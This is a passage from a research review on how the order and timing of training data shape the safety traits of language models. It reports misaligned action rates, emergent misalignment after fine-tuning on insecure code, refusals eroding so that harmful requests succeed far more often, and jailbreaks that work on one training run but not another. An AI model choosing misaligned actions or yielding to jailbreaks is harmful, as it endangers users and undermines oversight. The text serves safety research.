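A third reply concerned reinforcement learning, where a model's behaviour affects the data it learns from, unlike in ordinary pretraining. An agent that happens to explore only one part of a game early on gets little experience of the rest, so a small initial difference can grow. The commenter expects this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety.

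### Whether early traits last

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues examined 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, a language model with 7 billion weights, to find out when traits appear (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026). For example, they compared the model's internal activations when it wrote as an evil character with those when it wrote as a harmless one. The average difference is a direction called a persona vector, and adding it to the activations makes the model's text more evil.

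Researchers could extract persona vectors, the directions that represent character traits, after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the finished model after all its alignment training, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. A usable direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B. These results show that a model's way of representing a trait can last. But a model that can portray an evil character needn't behave like one, so a checkpoint's persona vectors don't reveal which character the finished model will adopt.

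In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text described AI systems behaving either well or badly. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Before alignment training, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples and 51% for the model given bad ones.

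After identical alignment training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, while the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. The difference between these models lasted through alignment training. But the model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary model, so a check before alignment training would have ranked those two in the wrong order.

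The good examples didn't have to come early. Adding them only in the last 1% of training before alignment, using about a tenth as many tokens, gave a final misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that timing mattered more. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained one model on these comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in the final stage. After the same alignment training, the early model chose the risky action less often in moral dilemmas that its training had not targeted. The gap was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for models with 3 billion weights trained on five times as much text. Late comments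 worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when alignment training used answers in the same voice as the comments. Minder and colleagues also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models did worse on the tests of values afterward, but those with early comments stayed ahead. Early comments didn't clearly protect refusals, and one set of harmful requests went from succeeding about 2% of the time to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples kept the rate at about 2%. How well a trait survives further training therefore depends on both the trait and the training.

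The best time to introduce safety data can also depend on how people use the model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text added from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models. With a search method that discards continuations likely to be harmful, starting at the beginning was best. But models that started later also saw less safety text in total, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

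### Equal test scores, different futures

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested more directly whether current behaviour predicts later behaviour. They made six copies of a model with a billion weights, already trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. They then gave all six the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

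At this point the copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, abilities and following instructions, so nobody could have predicted from these tests how differently further training would affect them. Lu and colleagues then trained both to prefer answers that people or other models had rated as more helpful. This reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web copy but only 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task reduced refusals by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

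To see whether the order of the text mattered, they gave two further copies the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each lost on three sets of harmful requests:

| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The same texts in a different order led to different results, so the outcome was path dependent. But the later text had the lasting influence, which doesn't fit the idea that whatever a model learns first becomes fixed.

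The effect also shrank as the share of safety text fell. The safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion others, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage varied by 4.5 points between seeds, so it may be due to chance. A large commercial model would therefore probably need far more than 500 million tokens for a similar effect. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so part of what it kept was a general tendency to refuse.

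### Whether one aligned model predicts another

Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues repeated their pretraining with other seeds, so chance may explain some of the differences between their models. Repeating alignment training or fine-tuning takes less compute, and several studies have done so.

Some studies examine emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models, all but one with two seeds. Two became clearly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven showed no consistent effect. The three mixed cases are less contradictory than they sound. In Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, alignment scores fell with both seeds, by 0.99 and 2.06, but only the larger drop was statistically significant.

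Ordinary fine-tuning gave similar results in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). It made every model tested more harmful, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Some apparent differences between runs may also be measurement error. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared step-size schedules and found that the gaps between the resulting models shrank as the number of test questions grew.

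Models from different developers also relate values to one another in similar ways. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on one value at a time, such as honesty, and measured how this affected dozens of other values. They also mapped which values each model represents similarly. Maps from different models and training methods had an average correlation of 0.84 with each other. But the best maps had a correlation of only 0.45 with the measured side effects of training, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. So similar maps in two models are only a moderate guide to how training one value will change the others.

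The broad course of pretraining is more predictable. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models trained from six seeds in each of three architectures and found that they went through similar phases. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that changing the order of the text changed how long small models spent in each phase, but they still went through the same phases.

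This regularity doesn't extend to every detail of safety behaviour. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of pretraining seeds didn't include models trained to refuse harmful requests. It compared such models and found that identically trained ones can fail on different jailbreaks. A developer who tests one run and releases another could therefore miss some jailbreaks that work on the released model.
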